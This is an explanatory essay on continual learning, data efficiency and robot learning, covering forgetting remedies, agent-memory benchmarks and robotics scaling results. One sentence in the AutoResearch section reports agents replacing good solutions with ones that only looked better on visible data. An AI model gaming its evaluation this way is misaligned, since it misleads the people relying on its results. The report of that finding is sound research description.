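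In pretraining, language models still need around 100,000 times as many words as a child, and no experiment has brought a network close to a child's efficiency on the full range of what children learn. But nobody has shown that this gap is a limit in principle. Networks can learn grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, and when researchers tried to reduce the data needed, they quickly cut it several-fold, partly with decades-old techniques. The human brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but it probably doesn't use gradient descent, so its efficiency doesn't show that gradient descent can match it.

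The experiments do support a practical limit. Developers can make up for missing text with more compute, but the amount needed is large and rising, and so far this has been shown only in networks trained on a tiny fraction of a commercial data set. Since training is a one-off cost, models can stay thousands of times less data-efficient than children and still be worth building. The inefficiency matters more in fields with few records to learn from, such as research on a disease with 40 known cases. More passes over the web won't help much there, and the model has to generalise from what it learned elsewhere.

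Byrnes's hypothetical driver would be a better test than any current benchmark because both learners would start with the same prior experience. A network that had seen no more words, pictures and practice than a child gets, and then learned an adult skill in 30 hours, would refute the claim that deep learning can't match human efficiency. If such networks kept failing despite ample compute and many serious attempts, that would be much better evidence for Sutskever's missing principle than the ratio of tokens to words.

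## Learning on the job

Models can now work out an unfamiliar game within one session, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed, but they lose what they learned when the session ends, because their weights don't change.

Developers have several reasons for keeping the weights fixed. When all customers share one copy, a server can process many requests together, which costs much less than running different weights for each customer. A model that learned from one firm's contracts might reveal them to another firm. Safety tests done before release wouldn't cover later changes to the model, and users could deliberately teach it harmful behaviour. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, within a day of its release because users had got it to post racist abuse.

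Companies could probably handle these problems with enough money and care. A more basic obstacle is that training a network on new material tends to worsen its performance on what it learned earlier.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper that includes a short history of the field, traces the finding to 1989. A network with two weights is enough to show how it happens. Suppose the network predicts the bill in a café:

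bill = w₁ × coffees + w₂ × cakes

Both weights start at zero. In the first task, every customer buys one coffee and one cake and pays $10. The two weights affect the prediction equally, so gradient descent raises them together until both are 5 and the predicted bill is correct.

In the second task, every customer buys only a coffee and pays $3, but the network predicts $5. The squared error is (w₁ − 3)², so the gradient for w₁ is 2 × (5 − 3) = 4, and the gradient for w₂ is zero because nobody buys a cake. With a step size of 0.1, w₁ falls to 4.6, then to 4.28, and eventually to 3. The network now predicts the correct price for a coffee, but it predicts $8 for a coffee and a cake.

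The network could have done both tasks, since w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 7 fit all the bills. Gradient descent missed that solution because it was reducing only the second task's error. In a large network, each weight contributes to many skills, so training on a new skill changes weights that the old skills depend on. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts by training all its weights in the ordinary way. Its score on separate general-knowledge questions fell by 89%.

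### Losing the ability to learn

A network that trains on one task after another can also become worse at learning new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. The best-known demonstration is *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), by Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Richard Sutton and colleagues. *Nature* published a fuller version in 2024.

Researchers turned ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, into a long sequence of tasks. In each task, they trained a network to tell two kinds of object apart and tested it only on that pair, so forgetting earlier pairs didn't affect its score. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a network without hidden layers achieves. In another experiment, an 18-layer network learned 100 kinds of image, five at a time. At first it was more accurate than a network retrained from scratch whenever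 new kinds were added, but it finished about five percentage points behind.

Weight decay eased the problem, especially together with small random changes to the weights. Dohare and colleagues also introduced continual backpropagation, which resets a small fraction of the least-used units after each example and appears to preserve plasticity indefinitely. Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites explanations based on neurons that stop responding and on the curvature of the loss.

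There is less evidence from larger models. In 2025, Jacob Springer and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After they trained both to follow instructions, the version with more pretraining scored over 2% worse. This resembles loss of plasticity, although long pretraining on one mixture of text is quite different from training on 2,000 separate tasks. No public experiment has trained a frontier model on a comparable sequence of tasks.

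### Methods for learning without forgetting

The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. In the café example, alternating between the two kinds of bill moves the weights to 3 and 7. Adam Ibrahim and colleagues showed in 2024 that replay also works for language models that continue pretraining on hundreds of billions of new tokens. With 5% old text and a suitable schedule of step sizes, the models matched ones trained from scratch on all the data. Switching from English to German required about 25% old text.

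Replay requires access to the old data. Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017, instead estimates how much each weight matters to the old task and penalises changes to the important ones:

total loss = loss on the new task + λ × Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the weight after the old task, Fᵢ is its importance and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the café example, both weights matter equally to the first task. If λ × Fᵢ is 1, w₁ stops at 4 and w₂ stays at 5. The network's bill is then $1 too high for a coffee and $1 too low for a coffee and a cake. The method penalizes changes to each weight separately, so it doesn't account for the fact that lowering w₁ and raising w₂ by the same amount would leave the first bill unchanged.

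Lin's group proposed sparse memory finetuning, which limits how many weights change. Part of the network is a table with about a million memory slots, and each token uses only a few of them. For each new fact, the method trains only the slots that are used much more for that text than for ordinary text. With this method, the model learned the new facts equally well, and its general-knowledge score fell by 11% instead of 89%.

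Test-time training changes weights while the model is reading. Arnuv Tandon and colleagues published a version for long documents in late 2025:

1. The model reads a stretch of text and predicts each next token.
2. Gradient descent adjusts some of its weights to reduce the error.
3. The model reads the next stretch with the adjusted weights.

Earlier training sets the starting weights so that these adjustments help. As the text grew to 128,000 tokens, the model's loss improved as much as a standard transformer's, and at that length it ran 2.7 times as fast. It was much worse than the transformer at retrieving an exact detail from far back in the text. The adjusted weights also normally last only until the end of the document, so the method is so far a faster way to read long inputs. It would become continual learning if the model kept useful changes for later work.

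Google's Nested Learning, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues introduced in November 2025, treats a network as several learners that update at different speeds. In their model, Hope, some parts update after short stretches of text and others much less often. New information enters the fast parts first, while the slow parts preserve older knowledge. Hope did somewhat better than transformers of the same size on standard language tests, but those results are weak evidence about how well it would learn a job over several months.

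Self-distillation moves what a model learns in context into its weights. In the version that Idan Shenfeld and colleagues published in January 2026, the model attempts a task without help. The same model is then given a worked example and assigns probabilities to each token of that attempt. Gradient descent moves the unaided model's probabilities towards the aided ones. Because the model trains on its own attempts, it forgets less than it would by imitating someone else's text. It learned several skills in a row without getting worse at earlier ones. The method can teach only what the model can pick up from an example in its input.

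| Method | Scale of the published test | Relation to the current paradigm |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 10 billion parameters | Extends it |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Small networks, up to ten Atari games | Extends it |
| Sparse memory finetuning | About 1.3 billion parameters | Extends it |
| Test-time training | 3 billion parameters | Gives up fixed weights, keeps gradient descent |
| Nested Learning | 1.3 billion parameters | Gives up fixed weights, keeps gradient descent |
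| Self-distillation | About 7 billion parameters | Extends it |

All six methods rely on gradient descent, so if any of them succeeded, that would be weak evidence that deep learning needs a replacement. The tests used far smaller models than companies deploy, and most covered only a handful of tasks. Companies may have gone further without publishing. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) proposes offering continual learning as a service to deployed agents.

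### Patel's argument, and Sutton's

How much this matters depends on how far a model can get without learning on the job. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that language models' inability to learn this way is a huge bottleneck to their usefulness. He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks and couldn't get them to improve as his human editors had. In his view, people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements with practice.

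Patel compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by giving each student only one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next one, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker. No instructions would be good enough for this to work. Patel thought that if AI progress stopped altogether, existing models would take over less than a quarter of white-collar employment.

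He also gave even odds to two forecasts. The first was that by 2028, AI would do a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week. The second was that by 2032, it would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his channel and audience as well as a human editor would.

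In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also pointed to AI companies' spending on training environments that teach models to use browsers and spreadsheets. He wrote that this effort is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI isn't near if they won't. The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a company can profit from spreadsheet skills now even if it expects models to learn them unaided in three years.

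Patel's better point is that some jobs require skills that developers can't train into a model in advance. A biologist told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a network could easily be trained to do this. But each laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and building a training pipeline for every such task would cost more than it saved. Patel expected companies to release something they would call continual learning in 2026, but thought that matching humans' ability to learn on the job might take another five to ten years.

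Patel would add continual learning to language models, but Sutton thinks imitation is the wrong place to start. In an interview with Patel in September 2025, Sutton argued that a language model learns what a person would say but gets no feedback in use on whether that was the right thing to do. An animal acts, sees what happens and adjusts throughout its life. Sutton thinks the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything beforehand, since every workplace has its own people and peculiarities.

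Part of this criticism applies less to recent models than to pure text predictors. In reinforcement learning, a model does learn from the results of its own attempts, although developers choose the tasks and stop the process before release. The remaining criticism is that the model doesn't learn after release. But Sutton's own research suggests that loss of plasticity can be overcome, because continual backpropagation, which he helped develop, only slightly modifies ordinary training. His claim about imitation may still be right, but he has offered no proof that a network first trained to imitate people can't later learn from experience.

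### The case for long inputs, notes and retraining

Amodei answered in a February 2026 interview with Patel that models may not need to learn as people do. A model can read a million tokens at once, about as much as a person takes in over days or weeks of work. He regards longer inputs as mostly an engineering problem.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar case in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. The saxophone student gets one page of notes, but a model can get hundreds of thousands of tokens, search millions more and write its own tools. If a few corrected paragraphs are enough to teach a model Patel's style within a session, Patel could start every session with a collection of them. Mowshowitz also pointed out that employers spend years training people, while hardly anyone has put comparable effort into training a single AI worker. He was inclined to take the other side of both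 of Patel's bets.

Research on agents that learn from written notes predates this debate. *CLIN* (2023), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes an agent that kept notes on its attempts at simulated science experiments. Without any change to its weights, it beat an earlier note-taking agent by 23 points on repeated trials, and its notes raised its first-attempt score on new tasks by 13 points.

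Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, replied to Patel that companies could fine-tune a model on data from its work every week, and eventually every day. He saw an even chance of human-like learning by the end of 2028, because he expected AI researchers to replace this clumsy method with a better one. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered that people also learn by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. Current models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each adjustment, but he considers these differences of degree. He also thinks that something other than learning on the job holds models back on most useful tasks.

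Frequent retraining already happens in one narrow product. Cursor, which makes coding software, reported in September 2025 that it updated its autocomplete model several times a day, using reinforcement learning based on which suggestions users accepted. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. But Cursor trained one model for everyone from hundreds of millions of requests a day. That method works for learning what programmers in general want, while Patel's editor has to learn what one person wants from a few corrections.

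### What long inputs cost and what notes leave out

Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours. At 150 words a minute, an employee who read or listened throughout would take in 9 million words, or about 12 million tokens. A million tokens covers only two working weeks. Amodei's comparison is therefore fair for a short project but not for Patel's editor, who would also have watched a lot of video.

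Keeping everything in the input is expensive too. If an agent adds 1,000 tokens at each step and rereads the whole record before the next one, it will have read about 500 million tokens after 1,000 steps, although the record is only a million tokens long. Providers store intermediate results, which typically cuts the price of rereading to about a tenth, but the total cost still grows with the square of the number of steps. Updating the weights costs more at first but doesn't lengthen later inputs.

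An agent can avoid the rereading by summarising, but the summary may leave out what matters. Patel complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undid an optimisation he had worked hard on because its summary omitted the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggested putting the reason in a code comment. This should work when the user can state the reason, but the biologist may recognise a macrophage without being able to explain how. She could give the model a hundred labelled images, which would probably help, but someone has to collect a new set for each task. A saxophonist also has to train her breath and fingers, which a written record can't do for her.

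### Measuring improvement

Most benchmarks can't settle this argument because they test each task separately, so a high score may come entirely from skills the model had at the start. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) make a similar complaint in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, that methods for improving agents are mostly judged by one gain on a fixed test. Several benchmarks from 2026 instead compare the same agent with and without its earlier experience.

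*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) presents sequences of related problems in six areas: programming, databases, radio signals, disease outbreaks, sales forecasts and poker. Each sequence has a hidden pattern that an agent can discover only by working through the problems. In the database task, for example, the agent answers 40 questions about product reviews, with at most 15 exploratory queries for each. The column names are obscure, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. An agent that remembers these quirks needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the tables change, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

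The benchmark measures learning by a normalised gain:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 from a fresh start and 55 with experience has gained 15 of the 60 points available to it, or 25%. Better starting skill doesn't count as learning, because each agent is compared with its own score from a fresh start.

| How the agent keeps its experience | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
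|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the input | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Mem0, which retrieves stored memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| Full history in the input | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Full history in the input | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | $49.6 |
| Its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
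| Full history in the input | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% ± 3.8 | $7.6 |
| Its own notes | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% ± 3.0 | $13.3 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| Its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.3 |
| Full history in the input | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15.2 |

Agents with fixed weights improved with experience, which favours Amodei. But Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gained less from their own notes than from the full history, which fits Patel's complaint about summaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained slightly more from its notes, although the margins of error overlap. Gemini 3 Flash also gained more from experience than the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Sonnet gained more than the more capable Opus.

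Gains varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Claude Code gained 65.1% on sales forecasts and 43.6% on databases. The best system overall, Sonnet with its full history, gained very little on programming, poker or disease outbreaks. Agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback. They also gave too much weight to the latest observations and lost earlier knowledge that was still useful. Asawa and colleagues didn't test any method that updates weights, so their results can't show whether the newer training methods would do better.

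*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) examines how the choice of tasks affects such results. It compares ordinary sequences of coding, research and language tasks with sequences built so that earlier solutions, evidence or procedures are useful later. The comparison includes the paper's own memory system, MemProbe, which discards unreliable experiences before storing the rest. Ordinary sequences hardly distinguished good memory designs from bad ones, while the purpose-built sequences did so more clearly. On ordinary sequences and tasks held back for testing, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made agents worse. A company whose jobs have little in common might therefore see little benefit from an agent's memory.

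Written memories can interfere with each other much as weights do. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tests an agent that repairs code and stores instructions for itself. Across 27 sequences, keeping separate memories for each family of tasks raised average performance by 0.063 compared with one shared memory, but by only 0.055 compared with no new memories, so the shared memory was slightly worse than none. The network could not forget because its weights were fixed, but lessons from one kind of task still made the agent worse at another.

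*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on machine-learning research. Five agents each worked through sequences of three to five related problems, with 30 minutes per problem. In one condition, the agent kept its session and files from one problem to the next, and in the other it started each problem afresh.

Experience mostly made the agents faster. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the experienced agents' best solutions scored an average of 24 points higher on a 100-point scale than those of agents without experience, but by the deadline the gap was 1.2 points. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol finished 0.9 and 0.8 points lower with experience. Only Sonnet 4.6 finished with a substantial average gain, 7.6 points. Its median gain was 1.3 points, so a few problems account for much of the average. Most comparisons used a single pair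 of runs.

The advantage came from reaching a working solution sooner or starting with a better one. Once Qin and colleagues corrected for both, none of the agents improved its solutions faster because of its experience. Sometimes an agent applied an old lesson where it didn't fit, or replaced a good solution with one that only looked better on the data it could see. On the artificial data sets, however, four of the five agents benefited more later in the sequence, as expected if useful experience accumulates.

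In a test with notes alone, agents read notes from related problems, notes from unrelated problems, or no notes. Related notes gave three of the four agents better first solutions than unrelated notes did, but those three took longer to find good solutions overall. The fourth, Sonnet, showed the opposite pattern. *SCLATE* (2026), which covers ten models, also finds that models differ widely in how they use the same memory.

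*Continual Learning Exam* uses more realistic work but tests learning less well. Each of its 120 tasks has five linked assignments, such as upgrading a chip design and later writing to customers about its faults, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. Claude Code with Opus 5 passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second try. But an agent that learned nothing and had a 75% chance of passing each assignment would finish 0.75⁵, or 23.7%, of the tasks. Without a comparison in which the agent starts each assignment afresh, we can't tell from these scores whether the agent learned poorly or the work was difficult.

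The task sequences in these benchmarks are all short compared with a job, and none of the benchmarks follows an agent for anything close to six months. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) goes further than most, with 100 tasks in each of five fields and a comparison with independent runs.

### What agents achieved with fixed weights

By 2026, agents with fixed weights were doing a lot of valuable work without human-like learning. METR, for example, credited AI with most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. This counts against any claim that AI needs continual learning to do useful work. It counts less against Patel, who had singled out software engineering as the field where text summaries work best, because code, tests and comments already record most of what a worker needs to know. His argument is strongest for jobs where little of that is written down, and the evidence from inside AI companies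 hardly covers such jobs.

It does bear on the gap between Patel's date of 2032 and Kokotajlo's of 2028. Kokotajlo expected AI to speed up the research that would solve the problem. Patel found it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build that ability. Frozen models have since sped up at least one company's research, so they can evidently contribute without it. But they may still be much better at running and refining experiments than at finding the missing idea, if there is one.

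## Skill in the physical world

Physical work leaves even fewer written records than office work. A recipe lists ingredients but doesn't specify how firmly to hold an egg. Robotics companies have to create most of their training data themselves, whereas language models learned from text that people had already written for each other.

### Why robots are harder to scale

The network that controls a robot, called a policy, receives camera images and joint positions and outputs motor commands. Developers mostly train it by imitation. A person steers the robot by remote control (teleoperation) while a computer records the images and commands, and the network learns to predict the commands. Each hour of this data takes at least an hour of human work.

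Videos of people folding laundry are a cheaper source of data, but they don't include the forces or motor commands behind the movements. Simulators are also cheaper and supply both, and they work well for walking. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained one policy on about 1,000 simulated bodies, including humanoids and six-legged machines, and it then controlled real robots without further training. Handling objects is much harder to simulate because it depends on friction and tiny deformations where a finger meets a surface. The roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

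Practice is also slow. Generalist, a robotics company, reports that its robot folds a box in 12.1 seconds. At that speed, a million attempts would take one robot 140 days without a break. With enough chips, a developer can run a million attempts at a programming task in parallel.

Mistakes also compound over a long task, as they do in a long text. If a single failed step ruins the task, the chance of completing 100 steps is the success rate per step raised to the power of 100.

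| Success per step | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

A robot that is 99% reliable at each step fails most of the time on a task with 100 steps. As with language models, recovering from errors raises the success rate. If the robot notices and repairs nine out of ten failures, its effective reliability per step rises to 99.9%, and it finishes 90% of its tasks. But it can only repair some failures. It can refold a crumpled towel, for example, but can't undo dropping a glass.

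A robot trained by imitation can also compound its mistakes. After a small mistake, it may be in a position that no demonstrator was ever in, where it hasn't learned what to do, so it makes more mistakes. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that the expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. With an error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps, that allows up to 10 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 if no mistake led to another. Practice with corrections reduces the problem but again takes time on a real robot.

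### Predicting words and modelling the world

The first of LeCun's two objections to language models is that text leaves out too much of the physical world, but Byrnes's point about people born blind counts against this objection.

LeCun's second argument, about what a network should predict, is stronger. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because there are only about 100,000 of them, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. A network that must predict each pixel of a windblown tree uses most of its capacity on details that no one could predict, and if it minimises the average error, it produces a blur of all the possible futures. LeCun concludes that a network should predict an abstract description of what happens next, and that a machine should choose its actions by comparing their predicted results.

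This is a good argument about efficiency, but it doesn't prove that a network can't acquire a model of the world by predicting tokens. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on only lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the turns of New York taxi journeys. It gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67%.

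These experiments suggest that token prediction can produce a partial model, which may fail when conditions change. This matters more for a robot than for a chatbot, because a robot's surroundings change constantly.

### Touch and hands

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, accepts that large-scale learning has transformed speech recognition, vision and language. But in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that all three successes depended on earlier technology for recording what people hear, see and write. Speech systems, for instance, use sound-processing methods that engineers developed for telephone networks. Nobody has built comparable technology for recording, storing and replaying touch.

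The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. When her fingertips were anaesthetised, she fumbled and dropped matches and took four times as long. In 2025, Tesla and Figure, two makers of humanoid robots, were planning to train them largely on videos of people at work, which don't record what the workers' hands feel.

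Brooks also thinks robot hands are inadequate. Factories still mostly use two-fingered grippers and suction cups, because nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough. He thinks humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years from profitable use. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the question, as do the companies he criticises.

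The match experiment shows that touch helps a great deal, but the woman did eventually light the match. She could still feel forces in her muscles and had a lifetime of experience with touch, so a robot without either might do worse. As examples of what robots can't do, Brooks cites fifteen household challenges listed by his colleague Benjie Holson. Within three months, Physical Intelligence, which develops general-purpose robot policies, reported that a fine-tuned model had solved several very hard tasks of this kind. The company's later tests include making a peanut butter sandwich and turning a shirt inside out, using two-fingered grippers, cameras and joint positions. Robots can evidently do more with vision than Brooks's argument suggests, although the company ran these tests itself and they don't require fine finger movements.

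### A gap of 100,000 years

Goldberg argues for a limit in practice. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data behind a large vision-language model, a figure he takes from Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. A rough calculation for text alone gives a similar result:

15 trillion tokens × 0.75 = 11 trillion words

11 trillion words ÷ 250 words a minute = 45 billion minutes, or about 86,000 years

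That assumes no time spent sleeping. The largest teleoperation data set that Goldberg knew of contained about one year of data, which companies had collected in under a year. At that rate, they would need 100,000 years to match the text and images.

Goldberg uses his estimate to show that current collection methods are too slow, but he agrees with Sutton that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots. He proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then letting them collect data as they work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting over 100 million packages. This data set is far larger than the teleoperation one but covers a much narrower range of tasks. The Robot Report describes a heated debate among roboticists about whether to rely on more data or on conventional engineering.

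The estimate assumes that robots need as much data as language models, which nobody knows, and that data collection won't speed up, which it soon did. In November 2025, three months after Goldberg's editorial, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* announced a data set of 270,000 hours, or 31 years. By April 2026, the company had over 500,000 hours, or 57 years. If the data are equally useful, this reduces the gap from a factor of 100,000 to about 1,750. The data come from people who wear recording devices or hold grippers during ordinary work, so no robot has to be present.

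### Evidence that robots follow scaling laws

Generalist reports that a robot model's error falls as a power law of the amount of pretraining data:

L(D) = (D꜀/D)^α

Here L is the error in predicting the next action after training on a particular task, D is the number of recorded action sequences in pretraining, and D꜀ and α are constants fitted for each task. The text of the announcement gives no value for α, which determines how much more data is needed to reduce the error. If α were 0.3, halving the error would take about 10 times the data, but if it were 0.1, it would take about 1,000 times. The formula also lets the error approach zero as data grows, so it can't hold indefinitely if some human actions are unpredictable.

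A network with 1 billion parameters stopped benefiting from more data, while networks with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. Generalist also found that the quality and variety of the data mattered more than the amount.

Academic work supports the last point. In 2024, Fanqi Lin and colleagues at Tsinghua University collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran over 15,000 trials on real robots. Performance with new objects in new places improved roughly as a power law of the number of training objects and places. Adding demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. For two tasks, four people collected enough varied data in one afternoon for the robot to succeed about 90% of the time in places it had never been.

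Generalist has since published two more models, and all of these results are its own claims:

| Model | Date | Pretraining | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-0 | November 2025 | 270,000 hours | Up to 99% on some tasks, with over 550 hours of task data |
| GEN-1 | April 2026 | Over 500,000 hours | 99% on average on three tasks, with about an hour of robot data for each |
| GEN-1.5 | August 2026 | Over eight months of continuous training | 59% on ten tasks after one demonstration, 83% after brief training |

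The three GEN-1 tasks were servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. The GEN-0 network's average success rate on them was 19% without pretraining and 64% with it. This is good evidence for pretraining, because the network was otherwise the same. The rise to 99% with GEN-1 is harder to interpret, because Generalist also added reinforcement learning and changed how the model runs. Generalist says other tasks have not reached 99%.

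Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a physical version of in-context learning. Developers put one recorded demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds into the model's input, and the robot attempts the task immediately. Training the model instead for ten gradient steps on five minutes of demonstrations raises average success to 83% and changes the weights by less than 0.15%. This is some evidence that robots can also learn new tasks from little data once they have broad experience. But the tasks were short, such as opening a zip or taking money out of a wallet. If a chore required five such skills, each with a 59% chance of success, the robot would complete it about 7% of the time.

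Physical Intelligence has followed a similar path from a different starting point. Its first model, π0, came out in October 2024. In April 2025, π0.5 tidied kitchens it had not seen before. In November 2025, π\*0.6 added reinforcement learning on real tasks. In March 2026, a new memory system let the company's models carry out tasks longer than ten minutes. The company opened its latest models to outside developers in October 2026.

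*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the version released in April. The largest part of the system is Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters that had already learned from text and images. A smaller network of 860 million parameters turns Gemma's output into movements. Physical Intelligence labelled each training recording with its speed, quality and mistakes, so the model could learn from clumsy attempts without copying them. Performance dropped when the researchers removed these labels.

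According to the company's tests, this single model roughly matched earlier models that had extra training for one job, such as making espresso or building boxes. It also folded shirts on a large two-armed robot for which the company had no laundry data, doing about as well as experienced human operators trying the task on that robot for the first time. At first, it could load a sweet potato into an air fryer only when a person told it what to do at each step. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their data set is too broad for them to say exactly how new the test instructions were. The Decoder covered the result under the headline *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

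The results bear on LeCun's argument because most of the network began as a token predictor, which was a useful start. But the company also used a separate model that generates a picture of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. These pictures helped the robot follow unusual instructions and were critical when it had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, the reverse of what it had practised.

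Independent tests are rarer and show lower success rates, though they mostly cover older models. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tried π0 in their own laboratory in 2025 and reported success rates of about 20% to 50% on simple tasks. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which Stanford researchers run with 50 simulated household tasks, the winning team adapted π0.5 and scored 26%, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. New objects can also be difficult. NVIDIA reports that its GR00T N1 model never succeeded with them, while the next version succeeded 15% of the time, or 55% after training on videos of people using the objects. None of these tests covers the best models of 2026, so outsiders can't yet confirm the highest reported success rates.

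### Planning with a world model

A world model predicts what will happen after each possible action. LeCun's preferred version is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder network turns each camera image into a list of numbers. A second network takes that list and an action and predicts the list for the next image. Gradient descent trains both networks so that the prediction matches the list the encoder produces for that next image. The error would be zero if the encoder gave every image the same list, so developers add safeguards that keep the lists different.

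To use the model, someone supplies an image of the goal. A planner tries many sequences of actions inside the model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. The robot carries out the first few actions, takes a new image and plans again. In 2025, LeCun's former group at Meta pretrained such a model, V-JEPA 2, on over a million hours of video and then trained it further on 62 hours of robot recordings. Robots using the model picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new laboratories with 65% to 80% success.

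The plan is only as good as the model's predictions, which may fail if the light changes or an object is unusually heavy. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *AdaJEPA*, a project at New York University with LeCun as a co-author, let the model correct itself while planning:

1. The planner chooses actions with the current model, and the system carries out the first few.
2. The model compares its prediction with what happened.
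3. One gradient step adjusts a few layers to reduce the error.
4. The planner uses the adjusted model to choose the next actions.

In a simulated task of pushing a block to a target, a model trained on 1,000 recordings of one shape succeeded 28.1% of the time with fixed weights and 60.8% when the researchers adjusted its weights. A model with fixed weights trained on 16 times as many recordings succeeded 43.5% of the time. In unfamiliar mazes, the adjustments raised the success rate from 53.3% to 66.0%, or to 78.7% when the researchers adjusted different layers. When the physics of the maze changed, the gains from adjustment were mostly smaller than the margin of error. Each adjustment added at most 0.03 seconds.

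These results are encouraging, but the tasks are very simple because the simulated worlds contain no hands, delicate objects or people. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) presents the method as a world model that keeps learning after training ends, but each attempt starts again from the same pretrained weights. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) studies changes to the model that persist when the environment has permanently changed. A robot that kept such changes for months would face the same forgetting problem as language models. Wang and colleagues add that small corrections may not be enough when a new environment has features missing from the training data.

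Other developers train policies inside a learned simulator that generates video. In 2025, Danijar Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 on about 2,500 hours of recorded play of the video game Minecraft. The program then practised entirely inside its own simulation and sometimes collected diamonds in the real game, which takes over 20,000 actions. In principle, this solves the problem of slow practice. But the simulator learns from recordings how the world responds to actions, so it lacks anything they leave out, including touch.

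Both approaches are still scaled deep learning. AdaJEPA differs from the current paradigm only in changing its weights during use. If world models turned out to be essential, LeCun would be right about language models, but developers could still build physical skill by scaling neural networks.

### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars are the longest-running test of whether such systems can work outside the laboratory. They are an easy case in some ways. A car has only a few controls, and a good driver avoids touching anything, so Brooks's argument hardly applies. Cars also collect data whenever people drive them.

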